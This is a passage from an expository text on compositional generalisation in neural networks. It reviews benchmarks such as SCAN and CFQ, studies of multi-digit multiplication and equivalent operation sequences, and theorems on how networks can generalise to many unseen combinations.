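| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

On the random split, one network got about 93% of new commands right after training on only 4% of all commands. But almost every phrase in those tests had already appeared in training as part of other commands.

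In the "jump" split, the network saw "jump" only on its own during training, although it saw "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of command. The same was true of "turn left", but its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". The network's representation of "run" was close to that of "look" (0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but the closest match for "jump" scored only 0.15. A learner that relies on similarity therefore had no similar command to connect "jump" to. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

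The best network failed on long commands partly because it stopped at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The "jump" test may mostly measure how quickly a network learns a new word. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, therefore built tests in which every word was common in training. When they held out only commands containing "jump around right", a network scored 98.43%. When they held out "around right" with every verb, it scored 2.46%, although it had seen "right" and "around left" many times.

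Loula and colleagues then added commands with "look around right" to the training set and tested the network on "jump around right". Accuracy climbed to about 70% with 64 extra examples and peaked with 512. They interpreted the slow rise as a sign that the network was learning about particular cases instead of learning a rule. That is plausible, but gradient descent changes a network gradually, so a network that ends up with a general rule could also improve slowly. The transfer from "look" to "jump" is a success, and it goes beyond swapping interchangeable fragments, because the two verbs never lead to the same actions.

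Results on SCAN also depend on the direction of translation. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to turn actions back into commands. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

### CFQ: the same parts in different combinations

Each SCAN split tests one kind of novelty that someone thought of in advance. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, developed a general method that keeps the parts alike in training and test but makes their combinations as different as possible. They give a simple example:

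- Training: "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?"
- Test: "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

Both sets contain the same names, verbs and question patterns equally often, but pair them differently.

To measure the difference between training and test, let pᵢ be the share of part or combination i in the training set and qᵢ its share in the test set. The *divergence* is

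1 − Σᵢ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α).

The measure is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for parts and 0.1 for combinations. If an item is 100 times rarer in training than in the test, its term in the sum falls to 10% of its full value with α = 0.5, but only to 63% with α = 0.1. If the item is missing from training, the term is zero in both cases. The measure for parts is therefore sensitive to any mismatch in frequency, while the measure for combinations depends mostly on whether a combination occurs in training at all.

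They applied this to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, many about films, that a model has to translate into database queries. A program assigned the questions to training and test one at a time, so that the parts diverged by at most 0.02 and the combinations by as much as possible, about 0.7. With about 96,000 training questions, a transformer scored 98.5% on a random split and 17.9% on these *maximum-divergence splits*. Two other designs did about as badly. A common error was leaving out part of the question, such as the word "female" in a question about a female film producer.

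Across many splits into training and test sets, how much the combinations differed between the two sets accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in question length accounted for 11–22%. New combinations were therefore a bigger problem for these networks than long questions.

Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, tested whether more data would help, using between 10,000 and nearly 900,000 training questions. Even at a moderate divergence of 0.2, the error rate was about ten times as high as on a random split, however large the training set. More data stopped helping on random splits after 100,000 to 300,000 questions, but at high divergence errors were still falling at the largest size. Tsarkov and colleagues kept model size and the number of updates fixed, so a larger model might have made better use of the data.

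They also expanded the language. Adding about 15 grammar rules for new sentence structures raised the error rate more than adding nearly 190 rules for new words, although the new words allowed many more possible questions. The number of possible combinations is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to difficulty. Unlike a new word in a familiar sentence, which changes one part of the answer, a new structure changes how the parts fit together.

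### What later models achieved

Specialised methods eventually came close to perfect scores on SCAN and CFQ. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that many of them need extra training data or major changes to the network that have not proved useful beyond these benchmarks.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes another approach, which gives a large language model two prompts for SCAN, one with eight examples of how to split a long command and one with 14 examples of how to translate commands. To translate "look around right thrice", the model first translates "look right", then "look around right", and then the whole phrase, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a version of GPT-3 given an ordinary prompt scored 16.7% on a SCAN split, and methods like this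 raised accuracy to 99.7%.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to CFQ, where the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the question. A language model first breaks the question into grammatical parts. A program then picks examples that contain similar parts from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training set. The extended method scored 95% on average on the maximum-divergence splits.

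These scores are not directly comparable with those of networks trained from scratch, because the researchers showed the model how to break up the task, and its earlier training on ordinary text had already taught it that "jump" is a verb like "walk". Still, the results show that such a model can handle the combinations when it works in small steps. The system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scored 99.59% on SCAN after training only on other, randomly generated grammars, but it received SCAN's rules as part of its input. Transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer commands and new templates.

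Recent models can still fail when they have to give the whole answer at once. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) further trained the language models Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on these tests. They compared ordinary training on the correct answers with reinforcement learning based on eight attempts at each question.

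| Test | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, reinforcement learning | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 12% | 18–23% | 18% | 22–23% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 81% | 83–84% | 79% | 81% |

The ranges cover two reward schemes, one that rewards only exact answers and one that gives credit for the right parts and structure. Neither was consistently better. According to Fu and Liu, ordinary training makes models fall back on familiar patterns when they get a new combination wrong, and reinforcement learning reduces this tendency.

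Scores on CFQ are far above the 17.9% of 2019, but scores on long SCAN commands are about the same as in 2017. Earlier training on text and code probably helps more with film questions and database queries than with writing out up to 48 actions in the right order. Both models are small by current standards, so these scores don't indicate what the leading systems can do.

### Multiplication as a graph of steps

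Multi-digit multiplication also combines familiar parts, because every problem uses the same few operations. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, represent each calculation as a graph in which every intermediate result is a point and arrows show which results it depends on. To calculate 7 × 49:

1. Multiply 7 × 9 = 63, write down 3 and carry 6.
2. Multiply 7 × 4 = 28.
3. Add the carried 6 to get 34.
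4. Put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

A *subgraph* is part of this graph, such as the calculation of 63 from 7 and 9. Problems with more digits have larger graphs but contain many of the same small subgraphs.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with sizes up to four digits by two and three digits by three. The model was almost perfect on held-out problems of these sizes, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Training it to write out the intermediate steps gave the same pattern. Continuing to train for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not help either.

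The test within the trained sizes is easy for a learner that matches pieces. Training covered most of the possible problems, so a new problem usually differed from many training problems in only one digit. Even so, GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, failed on three-digit problems after training from scratch on 90 million problems of up to four digits by four.

Dziri and colleagues looked for evidence of matching by counting how often the subgraphs in each test problem had appeared in training. Subgraphs from problems the models solved correctly had appeared much more often than subgraphs from problems they got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models mostly match pieces of calculations instead of applying a general procedure.

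The fine-tuned model also gave correct answers that did not follow from its written steps. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size left out of its fine-tuning, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the steps. The model may have memorised some of these products from its earlier training.

### Which digits a model can guess

A model can get part of a product right without doing the whole calculation. To predict which parts, Dziri and colleagues use *relative information gain*, which measures how much some input digits X reveal about an output digit Y:

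(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the *entropy* of Y, its uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The result is 0 if knowing X does not reduce the uncertainty about Y, and 1 if X determines Y.

The last digit of a product can be worked out by hand. There are 100 possible pairs of last digits in the two numbers. Of these, 27 give a product ending in 0, nine give 5, 12 each give 2, 4, 6 and 8, and four each give 1, 3, 7 and 9. The entropy of this distribution is 3.034 bits. Learning the last digit of one of the numbers leaves the following uncertainty:

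| Last digit of one number | Possible last digits of the product | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 5 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 10 | 3.32 bits |

The average over the ten digits is 2.358 bits, so the relative information gain is (3.034 − 2.358) / 3.034 = 0.223. The last digits of both numbers together determine the last digit of the product, so their relative information gain is 1.

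The first digits of the two numbers together have a gain of about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. No pair of input digits has a gain above 0.11 for the product's second-to-last digit. The models' mistakes fitted these figures, as their wrong answers often had the correct first and last digits.

Dziri and colleagues describe both as surface patterns, but only the first digit involves a shortcut. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model that uses them follows the correct rule for that digit.

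### From correlation to matching

The link between familiar subgraphs and correct answers supports the matching explanation but does not prove it. Dziri and colleagues compared subgraphs with the same number of successive steps. Among these, the ones that involve fewer digits occur in more training problems and are easier to calculate, so their simplicity could explain both their frequency and the model's success. Practice also helps any learner, including one that has learned the general procedure but carries out some steps unreliably.

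A stronger test would be to remove certain subgraphs from the training data and retrain the model, as researchers did with similar images in the CLIP experiment. If accuracy fell mainly on problems that need those subgraphs, matching would be a much more likely explanation.

The collapse on larger problems also has several possible explanations. A learner that matches large pieces would fail there, but so would one that knows the right operations and cannot apply them to digits in new positions. Small errors could add up as well. If each step is right with probability 1 − ε, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, then all n steps are right with probability

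(1 − ε)^n.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a system gets all ten steps of a calculation right 90% of the time, and all 100 steps right 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues prove more general versions of this result and argue that transformers may be inherently limited on long calculations. But the proofs apply to any system with a constant error rate. At an error rate of 0.01%, all 100 steps would be right 99% of the time, and a system that checks its work can do better.

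The multiplication results come from models of 2022 and 2023, so they are not evidence of the limits of models in 2026. Current models can also use tools, such as the Python program in the experiment on false cues, to do a long multiplication in one line of code. The model still has to choose the right calculation, but it no longer has to work through it digit by digit.

### When a new sequence computes a familiar function

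Pruthi and colleagues found that results on multi-step tests also vary so much because different sequences of operations can compute the same function. A test sequence that is absent from the training data may therefore compute the same function as one the model was trained on.

Small transformers were trained to apply a sequence of operations to a string of six letters. The input names the operations and gives the string. *Direct models* learn to produce only the final answer, while *step-by-step models* also learn to write the result of each operation. The tests use new sequences made up of operations that each appeared in training.

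In one set of tasks, the six operations are random substitution codes, which each replace every letter with a different one. Almost every sequence of these codes computes a different function. The direct models fitted their training data and did well on new strings when they had seen the sequence in training. On new sequences they scored exactly 0%, whether the sequences had two operations or six.

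With two operations, the network fails even though the training set contains enough information to solve the test. Suppose the test asks for code A followed by code B, and the training set includes A–C, D–C and D–B. Comparing A–C with D–C shows which input to D produces the same intermediate letter as a given input to A, and D–B shows what B does to that letter. A learner that swaps interchangeable fragments could therefore find the answer. But with only 24 training sequences, the network could fit them all by memorising a separate 26-letter table for each.

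Pruthi and colleagues then added an operation that does nothing. With six codes and one such operation, there are 5,040 possible orders but only 720 different functions, because the do-nothing operation can go in any of seven places without changing the result. When a random 80% of the sequences are used for training, each test sequence has on average 4.8 equivalents in the training set. Direct models now scored close to 100%. In a separate test, they had to be trained on about four or five equivalents of a function before they generalised to another.

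### How much equivalence matters

The other set of tasks uses ordinary text operations, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or returning the most frequent letter (the alphabetically first one if there is a tie). Equivalent sequences of operations arise naturally here. Sorting "planet" and then taking the most frequent letter gives "a", and so does taking the most frequent letter and then sorting.

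Some sequences of steps give the same result only for certain inputs. Keeping the vowels of "planet" and then taking the most frequent letter, with ties going to the letter that comes first in the alphabet, gives "a", and so does the reverse order. For "object", the first order gives "e", but the reverse gives nothing because the most frequent letter is "b", which is not a vowel.

Pruthi and colleagues therefore ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two sequences if their answers agreed on at least 1% of the inputs, and treated all sequences connected by a chain of links as one class. They then varied the percentage of test sequences whose class also appeared in training.

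| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy stays below 100% even in the last row because some equivalences hold only for a few inputs and some classes have few members. A larger transformer gave similar results in the basic tests. In Gemma 3, a pretrained language model with 1 billion weights, accuracy also rose with shared equivalences.

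The threshold for calling two sequences equivalent makes a large difference:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no test sequences with equivalents | Accuracy, all test sequences with equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

With a threshold of 95%, two sequences that agree on 90% of inputs count as different, so the test can be full of near-copies of training sequences. An experimenter using that threshold would see 84% accuracy and conclude that the model can compute new functions.

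The substitution codes give cleaner evidence than the text tasks, because a random split of the codes was enough to produce 0% accuracy. In the classes that Pruthi and colleagues show, most members of a class end with the same few operations. Holding out a whole class of text tasks may therefore also change which operations come last, which could itself lower accuracy.

### Step-by-step models and new positions

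Step-by-step models did much better and were nearly perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on, even with the substitution codes. Each written step needs only one operation, so the model can compute a new function in familiar parts.

The models did well on sequences of other lengths only when these were close to the trained length. Pruthi and colleagues explain this mainly by the positions of the operations. Do-nothing operations filled the empty places in shorter sequences, so changing the length also changed where each operation usually appeared.

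To test this directly, the researchers made some operations common in a given position in training but rare there in the test, and did the reverse for the others. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference between training and test grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models were less sensitive to this difference when they encoded the distance between symbols instead of each symbol's absolute position, especially with the substitution codes. The strongest bias also reduced the number of different training sequences from 360 to 50. When the researchers controlled for this reduction, the effect of position on the text tasks was smaller but still clear.

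Equivalent sequences can also weaken step-by-step reasoning. On the text tasks, these models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results, as GPT-3 did in multiplication. With the substitution codes, which had no equivalents, the models got the final answer right exactly as often as they got the whole chain of steps right. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the steps it wrote, unless the test rules out other ways of reaching that answer.

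### Real programs

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in real code, using Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The model had to predict a program's output. The researchers chose nine functions, each with six programs that solve the same problem in different ways. They included four of a function's six programs in some training sets and tested the model on programs it had not seen.

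Accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs for the same function, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model was not just linking names to answers. Results varied between functions. The model did well on distanceTraveled only with equivalent programs in training, but it improved on minLength without them.

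Programs that solve the same problem often share pieces of code, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of shared code from that of equivalent function. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence may not be the only cause. The experiment with substitution codes gives stronger support for the mechanism, while the one with real programs suggests that the mechanism also matters in practice.

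### Checking whether a test combination is new

A new command in SCAN can have the same answer as a familiar one. For example, "walk and jump" and "jump after walk" both translate to WALK JUMP. All but 102 of the 20,910 commands contain "and" or "after", so nearly every command has a twin with the same answer. In a random split with 80% of the commands in training, about 80% of the test commands that have a twin have it in the training set. The twins can't explain all of the networks' success, though, because one network still scored about 93% when trained on only 4% of the commands.

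The same idea may explain a result in the "turn left" split that Lake and Baroni found counter-intuitive. "Turn left twice" has the same answer as "turn opposite left", which stayed in training, but no other phrase has the same answer as "turn left" or "turn left thrice". Lake and Baroni examined only one run, in which the network made 45 errors, all on commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". We would expect this pattern from a network that does better on familiar functions.

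A held-out combination of operations can compute the same function as a training combination, or nearly the same one, which can make a model look better at recombining operations than it is. A test designer can check for this by running the held-out and training combinations on the same inputs and removing test combinations whose answers agree too often with those of a training combination. The designer should also check that each operation appears in similar positions in training and test, because new positions can make the model look worse at recombining than it is.

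Keysers and colleagues replaced the specific names and relations in CFQ's database queries with placeholders and compared the resulting patterns. In the maximum-divergence splits, only 2–8% of the query patterns in the test sets also appeared in training, compared with 73% in a random split.

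## When networks generalise to exponentially many combinations

Step-by-step models did well on new sequences of familiar operations. Several theorems show that a learner can handle exponentially many combinations after training on a small selection, given certain assumptions about both the training data and the learner.

### Seeing every part and knowing how the parts combine

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, study networks that draw pictures from descriptions. Each picture shows two simple figures, called sprites. The description gives the position, shape, size and colour of each sprite, and the picture is

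f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)).

Here z₁ and z₂ describe the two sprites, φ₁ and φ₂ draw each one on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other.

The first condition is *compositional support*, which means that every sprite in the test pictures must also appear in training, though possibly with a different partner. In the main experiment, at least one sprite in each training picture had one of a few standard forms, while the other varied freely. The test used all possible pairs. Wiedemer and colleagues compared two networks. One draws the whole picture at once, and the other has two parts that draw the sprites separately before a fixed rule combines them. In the table, an R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the network does no better than predicting the average picture every time.

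| Network | Training pictures | R² on new pictures like those in training | R² on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | random pairs | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Single | one sprite in a standard form | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Two-part | one sprite in a standard form | 0.957 | 0.951 |

The single network could draw all pairs after training on random ones, so it was large enough for the task. With the restricted training set, it fitted the pictures in that set well but failed on new pairs, even though the set included every sprite. Its design did not include the assumption that the two sprites are drawn independently.

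The proof for the two-part network is easiest to follow when the picture is the sum of the two canvases. A small change to the first sprite then changes the picture by an amount that depends only on that sprite. Training covers all forms of the sprite, so these changes determine φ₁ everywhere, up to a constant. The same is true of φ₂. A two-part network that matches every training picture must therefore also match the pictures of new pairs.

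When sprites can overlap, the proof needs a second condition, *sufficient support*. Roughly, the training pictures together must show every pixel of each sprite, including the sprite behind. The theorem also assumes that the network fits the training distribution perfectly, uses the correct combining rule C, and starts from one picture whose parts are known.

Breaking the conditions usually caused the expected failures. When the training data left out a range of horizontal positions, the errors appeared exactly in that range. When the two sprites in training were always so similar that part of the rear one stayed hidden, R² on all pairs fell to 0.589. However, a combining rule with transparent pixels gave an R² of 0.979 even though no training set can meet the second condition for that rule, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

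A "part" in this theorem is a whole sprite. If small red hearts never appeared on the left in training, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will generalise to one there, so the number of combinations of position, shape, size and colour that training must cover can still grow exponentially. The combining rule is also unknown in many tasks, and Wiedemer and colleagues give language as an example.

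### Two combinations per value

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* proves that if a representation is linearly factored (a sum of one vector per value), two training combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and training includes the eight combinations marked "yes":

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
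|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | yes | – | – |
| Blue | – | yes | yes | – |
| Green | – | – | yes | yes |
| Yellow | yes | – | – | yes |

There is no red triangle in training, but its representation follows from three others:

red triangle = red circle − blue circle + blue triangle.

The representation of a red triangle equals that of a red circle plus that of a blue triangle minus that of a blue circle, because the contributions of "circle" and "blue" cancel. If the first number in the representation is 5 for a red circle, 7 for a blue triangle and 3 for a blue circle, it must be 5 + 7 − 3 = 9 for a red triangle. The other seven missing combinations can be worked out in the same way.

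The training combinations must also be linked. Suppose red and blue appeared only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars. Each value would still have two partners, but nothing would connect red to triangles. Adding a vector to the vectors for red and blue, and subtracting it from those for square and circle, would leave the representation of every training combination unchanged but change the one for a red triangle.

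The proof avoids this problem by using a training set that forms a ring, like the one in the table. One combination in the ring is redundant, so seven would be enough. The published proof treats all eight equations as independent, but this error doesn't affect the result. By the same reasoning, twelve ten-valued factors need only 109 suitably chosen combinations, the same number as in the design that changes one factor at a time.

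The proposition also assumes that the vectors for colours and shapes point in independent directions, so that a classifier can identify one factor without interference from the other. The vectors cannot all be independent if they outnumber the representation's dimensions.

The proposition also makes a more demanding assumption, that the representation is additive even for combinations absent from training. In the three-phase experiments, networks trained from scratch came close to additivity only after training on most of the combinations. The proposition therefore gives the number of combinations a classifier needs once it has a good representation, but not how many a network needs to develop one.

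### Training on more tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks can find the separate parts without a special design. Each of their tasks combines up to K of M building blocks, called modules. Six of 32 modules, for example, can go together in 906,192 ways. In the main experiments, each module is a table of numbers Θ, and a task turns an input x into the output

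y = Ω ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + … + z_MΘ_Mx).

The weight z is between 0.5 and 1 for each module in the task and 0 for the rest. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is the same for all tasks. A fully connected network receives x and a description of the task and has to produce y.

Redhardt and colleagues held out up to 99.9% of the tasks. Performance on the held-out tasks improved as they increased the number of modules or the number of modules per task, because the share left for training then contained more tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and was at most about 2,000 in families of up to roughly 100,000 tasks.

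Larger networks also did better, provided they had enough training tasks, even though they can memorise more tasks. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks. The main findings also held in a second set of tasks, where the network had to choose the best moves in a grid world for a given mix of preferences.

These results are compatible with the finding that more pictures did not help vision networks, because the extra pictures showed the same combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations of modules. New combinations helped the vision networks too. The vision networks also had to extract the factors from pixels, whereas Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks a description of each task.

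But the description did not have to be simple. The table shows results for 16 modules with up to three per task. The middle columns show how well a linear layer could read the modules and their weights, first from the description and then from the network's hidden units.

| Task description | Readable from the description (R²) | Readable from hidden units (R²) | Performance on held-out tasks (R²) |
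|---|---|---|---|
| List of module weights | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sentence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Worked examples only | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The networks had learned to recover the modules from scrambled descriptions and even from worked examples. Across network sizes and amounts of training data, networks with more readable modules also did better on held-out tasks. Some networks failed even when given the plain list, and the information became harder to read in their deeper layers. As with disentangled autoencoders, separate factors in the input were not enough for the networks to generalise.

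Redhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in four image generators, using prompts such as one for a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. Differences in how well a linear layer could read the parts of a prompt from the generator's hidden units accounted for 49–76% of the variation in success between types of prompt. This is weaker evidence, because a difficult prompt could make the parts harder to read and the picture harder to draw for separate reasons.

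### A compact solution exists

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network can come within an error ε of every task in such a family with a number of units that grows as

1/√ε + M.

The first layer adds up the selected modules, which takes a number of units proportional to M. The next layers multiply the result by x. ReLU units can't multiply directly, but

uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²) / 4,

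so it is enough to approximate squares with short straight lines. With n lines between 0 and 1, the error in a square is at most 1/(4n²), which is why the number of units grows with 1/√ε. A network that stored every task separately would need exponentially many units. The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

Generalisation also depends on the training tasks. Every module must appear in them, and no group of modules may appear only with one another. A group that does creates the same problem as the two separate blocks of colours and shapes. Breaking either condition caused failures in the experiments. Performance also dropped when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

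### What written steps make possible

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks with T steps and D possible operations at each step, which gives D^T tasks. A learner trains on N random tasks. It then receives worked examples of a new task and has to identify the operations. They proved that a suitable learner succeeds with a probability of at least 98% if it has enough worked examples and

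N ≥ D ln(100DT).

For twelve steps with ten operations each, 94 training tasks out of a trillion are enough. With T steps, D operations per step and N training tasks, the chance that a particular operation never appears at a particular step is (1 − 1/D)^N, which is at most e^(−N/D). There are DT combinations of operation and step, so the chance that any is missing is at most DT × e^(−N/D). This bound equals 1% when N = D ln(100DT). A further 1% allows for mistakes in identifying the new task. Once every operation has appeared at every step, the learner can work out each step of the new task separately.

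The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task, a finite list of candidate operations, and operations whose outputs differ enough to tell them apart. It also assumes that the examples show the output of every step.

Abedsoltan and colleagues use parity to show why this last assumption matters. Each task has k secret positions in a string of d bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits in those positions. If the examples give only the answer, the whole task is a single step with C(d, k) possible operations, and the formula requires more training tasks than exist. With written steps, the examples give the first secret bit, then the parity of the first two, and so on. The newly added bit is 1 if the parity changes from one step to the next, and 0 otherwise. At each step, the learner can therefore check only d positions to find one that has the right bit in every example.

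Transformers behaved much as the theory suggests. With ten bits and two secret positions (45 tasks), they did only slightly better than guessing on unseen tasks without written steps, however many tasks they had trained on, but with written steps they became nearly perfect as the number of training tasks grew. With 15 bits, about 122 training tasks were enough for over 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, whether there were three secret positions (455 tasks) or seven (6,435 tasks). A linear layer also recovered the secret position for each step from the transformer's internal state with 91–100% accuracy.

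This generalisation can fail when the training set is badly chosen. With ten bits and three secret positions listed in ascending order, there are 120 tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed the 20 tasks whose second secret position is 5 and trained on the other 100. Accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, about chance, although position 5 still appeared first or third in some training tasks. When they instead removed the eight tasks that include both 4 and 6, accuracy on those was 96.2%. The transformer could combine two positions that had never occurred together, but it couldn't use a familiar position at a new step. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar weakness when operations moved to new places in a sequence.

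The approach also worked on other tasks. In one, the model applied a sequence of additions and multiplications to a string of bits, and training on a few hundred sequences was enough for it to generalise to a family of over 33 million. In another, it translated a word through a chain of languages. Training on a few hundred chains was enough for it to generalise to about a million, but the number needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain instead of its logarithm. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that this is because small errors add up along the chain.

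### Modules that each see a small part of the input

A network's design can also reduce the amount of data it needs. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang et al., 2024) compares ordinary networks with *modular networks*, which add up the outputs of several smaller networks, called modules. Each module receives only b numbers computed from an input with m dimensions. In the paper's theory, the amount of data an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with m. If the right answer is also a sum of functions of b numbers, the amount a modular network needs depends on b and not on m, because each module has only a small problem to solve.

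The theory treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights. Under this theory, m makes no difference when there are more training outputs than weights. In larger networks, the formula for the error includes a term that grows in proportion to m, which is still far slower than exponential growth. Requiring the task to be a sum of small modules is an important restriction, because a task such as parity, where all the inputs interact, cannot be split this way.

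On a task built from sine waves, modular networks with random starting weights needed more data than ordinary networks, even though their design suited the task. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a stage before normal training that chooses which input directions each module receives. It searches for the directions that let the network fit the data with the smallest weights, on the assumption that the wrong directions require larger ones.

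With this extra stage, modular networks needed less data than ordinary ones and did nearly as well as networks given the correct directions. They also did better at naming every object in an input made of several CIFAR-10 photographs, even when the classes appeared in new combinations. However, they still needed more data for the sine-wave task as the number of dimensions grew. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks.

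### Recombining rare features

Feldman argues that memorising a rare training example can help a model with new inputs that resemble it. Zhou and colleagues show that memorisation can also help with inputs that resemble no training example but combine rare features the model has stored separately.

The theory covers linear models, such as one that predicts a shopping bill from the items bought. Suppose each receipt lists the items but shows only the total price. Many receipts include bread and milk, so their prices are easy to work out. A single receipt for bread, milk and saffron then reveals the price of saffron, and another for bread and truffles reveals the price of truffles. A model that fits these receipts exactly can predict the total for saffron and truffles together, even though no receipt includes both.

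This works if most receipts contain no more than one rare item. Zhou and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions about how quickly frequencies fall, a model can recover the weights of nearly all the features in its training data, including many that appear only once. If the totals contain random errors, each rare item adds an error of about the same size.

The same memorisation causes a leak in the kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld, which would store part of the saffron price under "bread and saffron". A linear model has no separate entry for pairs, so it has to store the whole price under "saffron". Memorisation therefore helps with new combinations when the model stores the parts rather than the whole combination.

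Zhou and colleagues tested this on neural networks that had to add three handwritten digits. The training set also included ten unfamiliar characters, each of which appeared only once and stood for a number from 0 to 9. Each test example contained two of these characters. Some networks processed each image separately before combining the results, and one mixed the three images from the first layer. They trained each network with and without a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented it from fitting the training data completely.

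| Network | Test loss without penalty | Test loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, combined by a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate images, combined by a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The networks that processed the images separately did much better when they memorised the training data. The network that mixed the images also memorised its training data without a penalty, but this didn't help it with new combinations. The test reused the exact character images from training, so it measured how well the networks recombined stored features, not whether they could recognise a rare character in new handwriting. Zhou and colleagues also warn that memorisation can do harm if a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to occur with a false cue.

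### What remains of the counting argument

The counting argument still holds for a lookup table. For other learners, the amount of data depends on how many factors interact. Suppose a learner knows only that the answer is a sum of terms, each of which depends on at most t factors. Such a sum has

1 + C(k, 1)(v − 1) + C(k, 2)(v − 1)² + … + C(k, t)(v − 1)^t

independent numbers, so the learner needs at least that many combinations to determine all the answers. For twelve factors with ten values each, this gives:

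| Factors that interact, at most | Minimum number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 109 |
| 2 | 5,455 |
| 3 | 165,835 |
| 6 | 541 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion |

A learner that finds a more specific rule can manage with far fewer.

An ordinary network has no built-in assumption that the answer is a sum of this kind, and the single network that drew sprites fitted its training pictures without learning how they were composed. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training tends towards simple solutions, and that storing tasks one by one becomes too complex as their number grows. This is plausible and fits the results of Pruthi and colleagues, whose small transformers apparently memorised their few training sequences. But a similar preference can also lead a large network to tell cows from camels by the background. Training on more combinations probably helps because it makes both memorisation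 and shortcuts more complex than learning the separate parts. None of these theorems predicts how many combinations an ordinary network trained by gradient descent needs for this.
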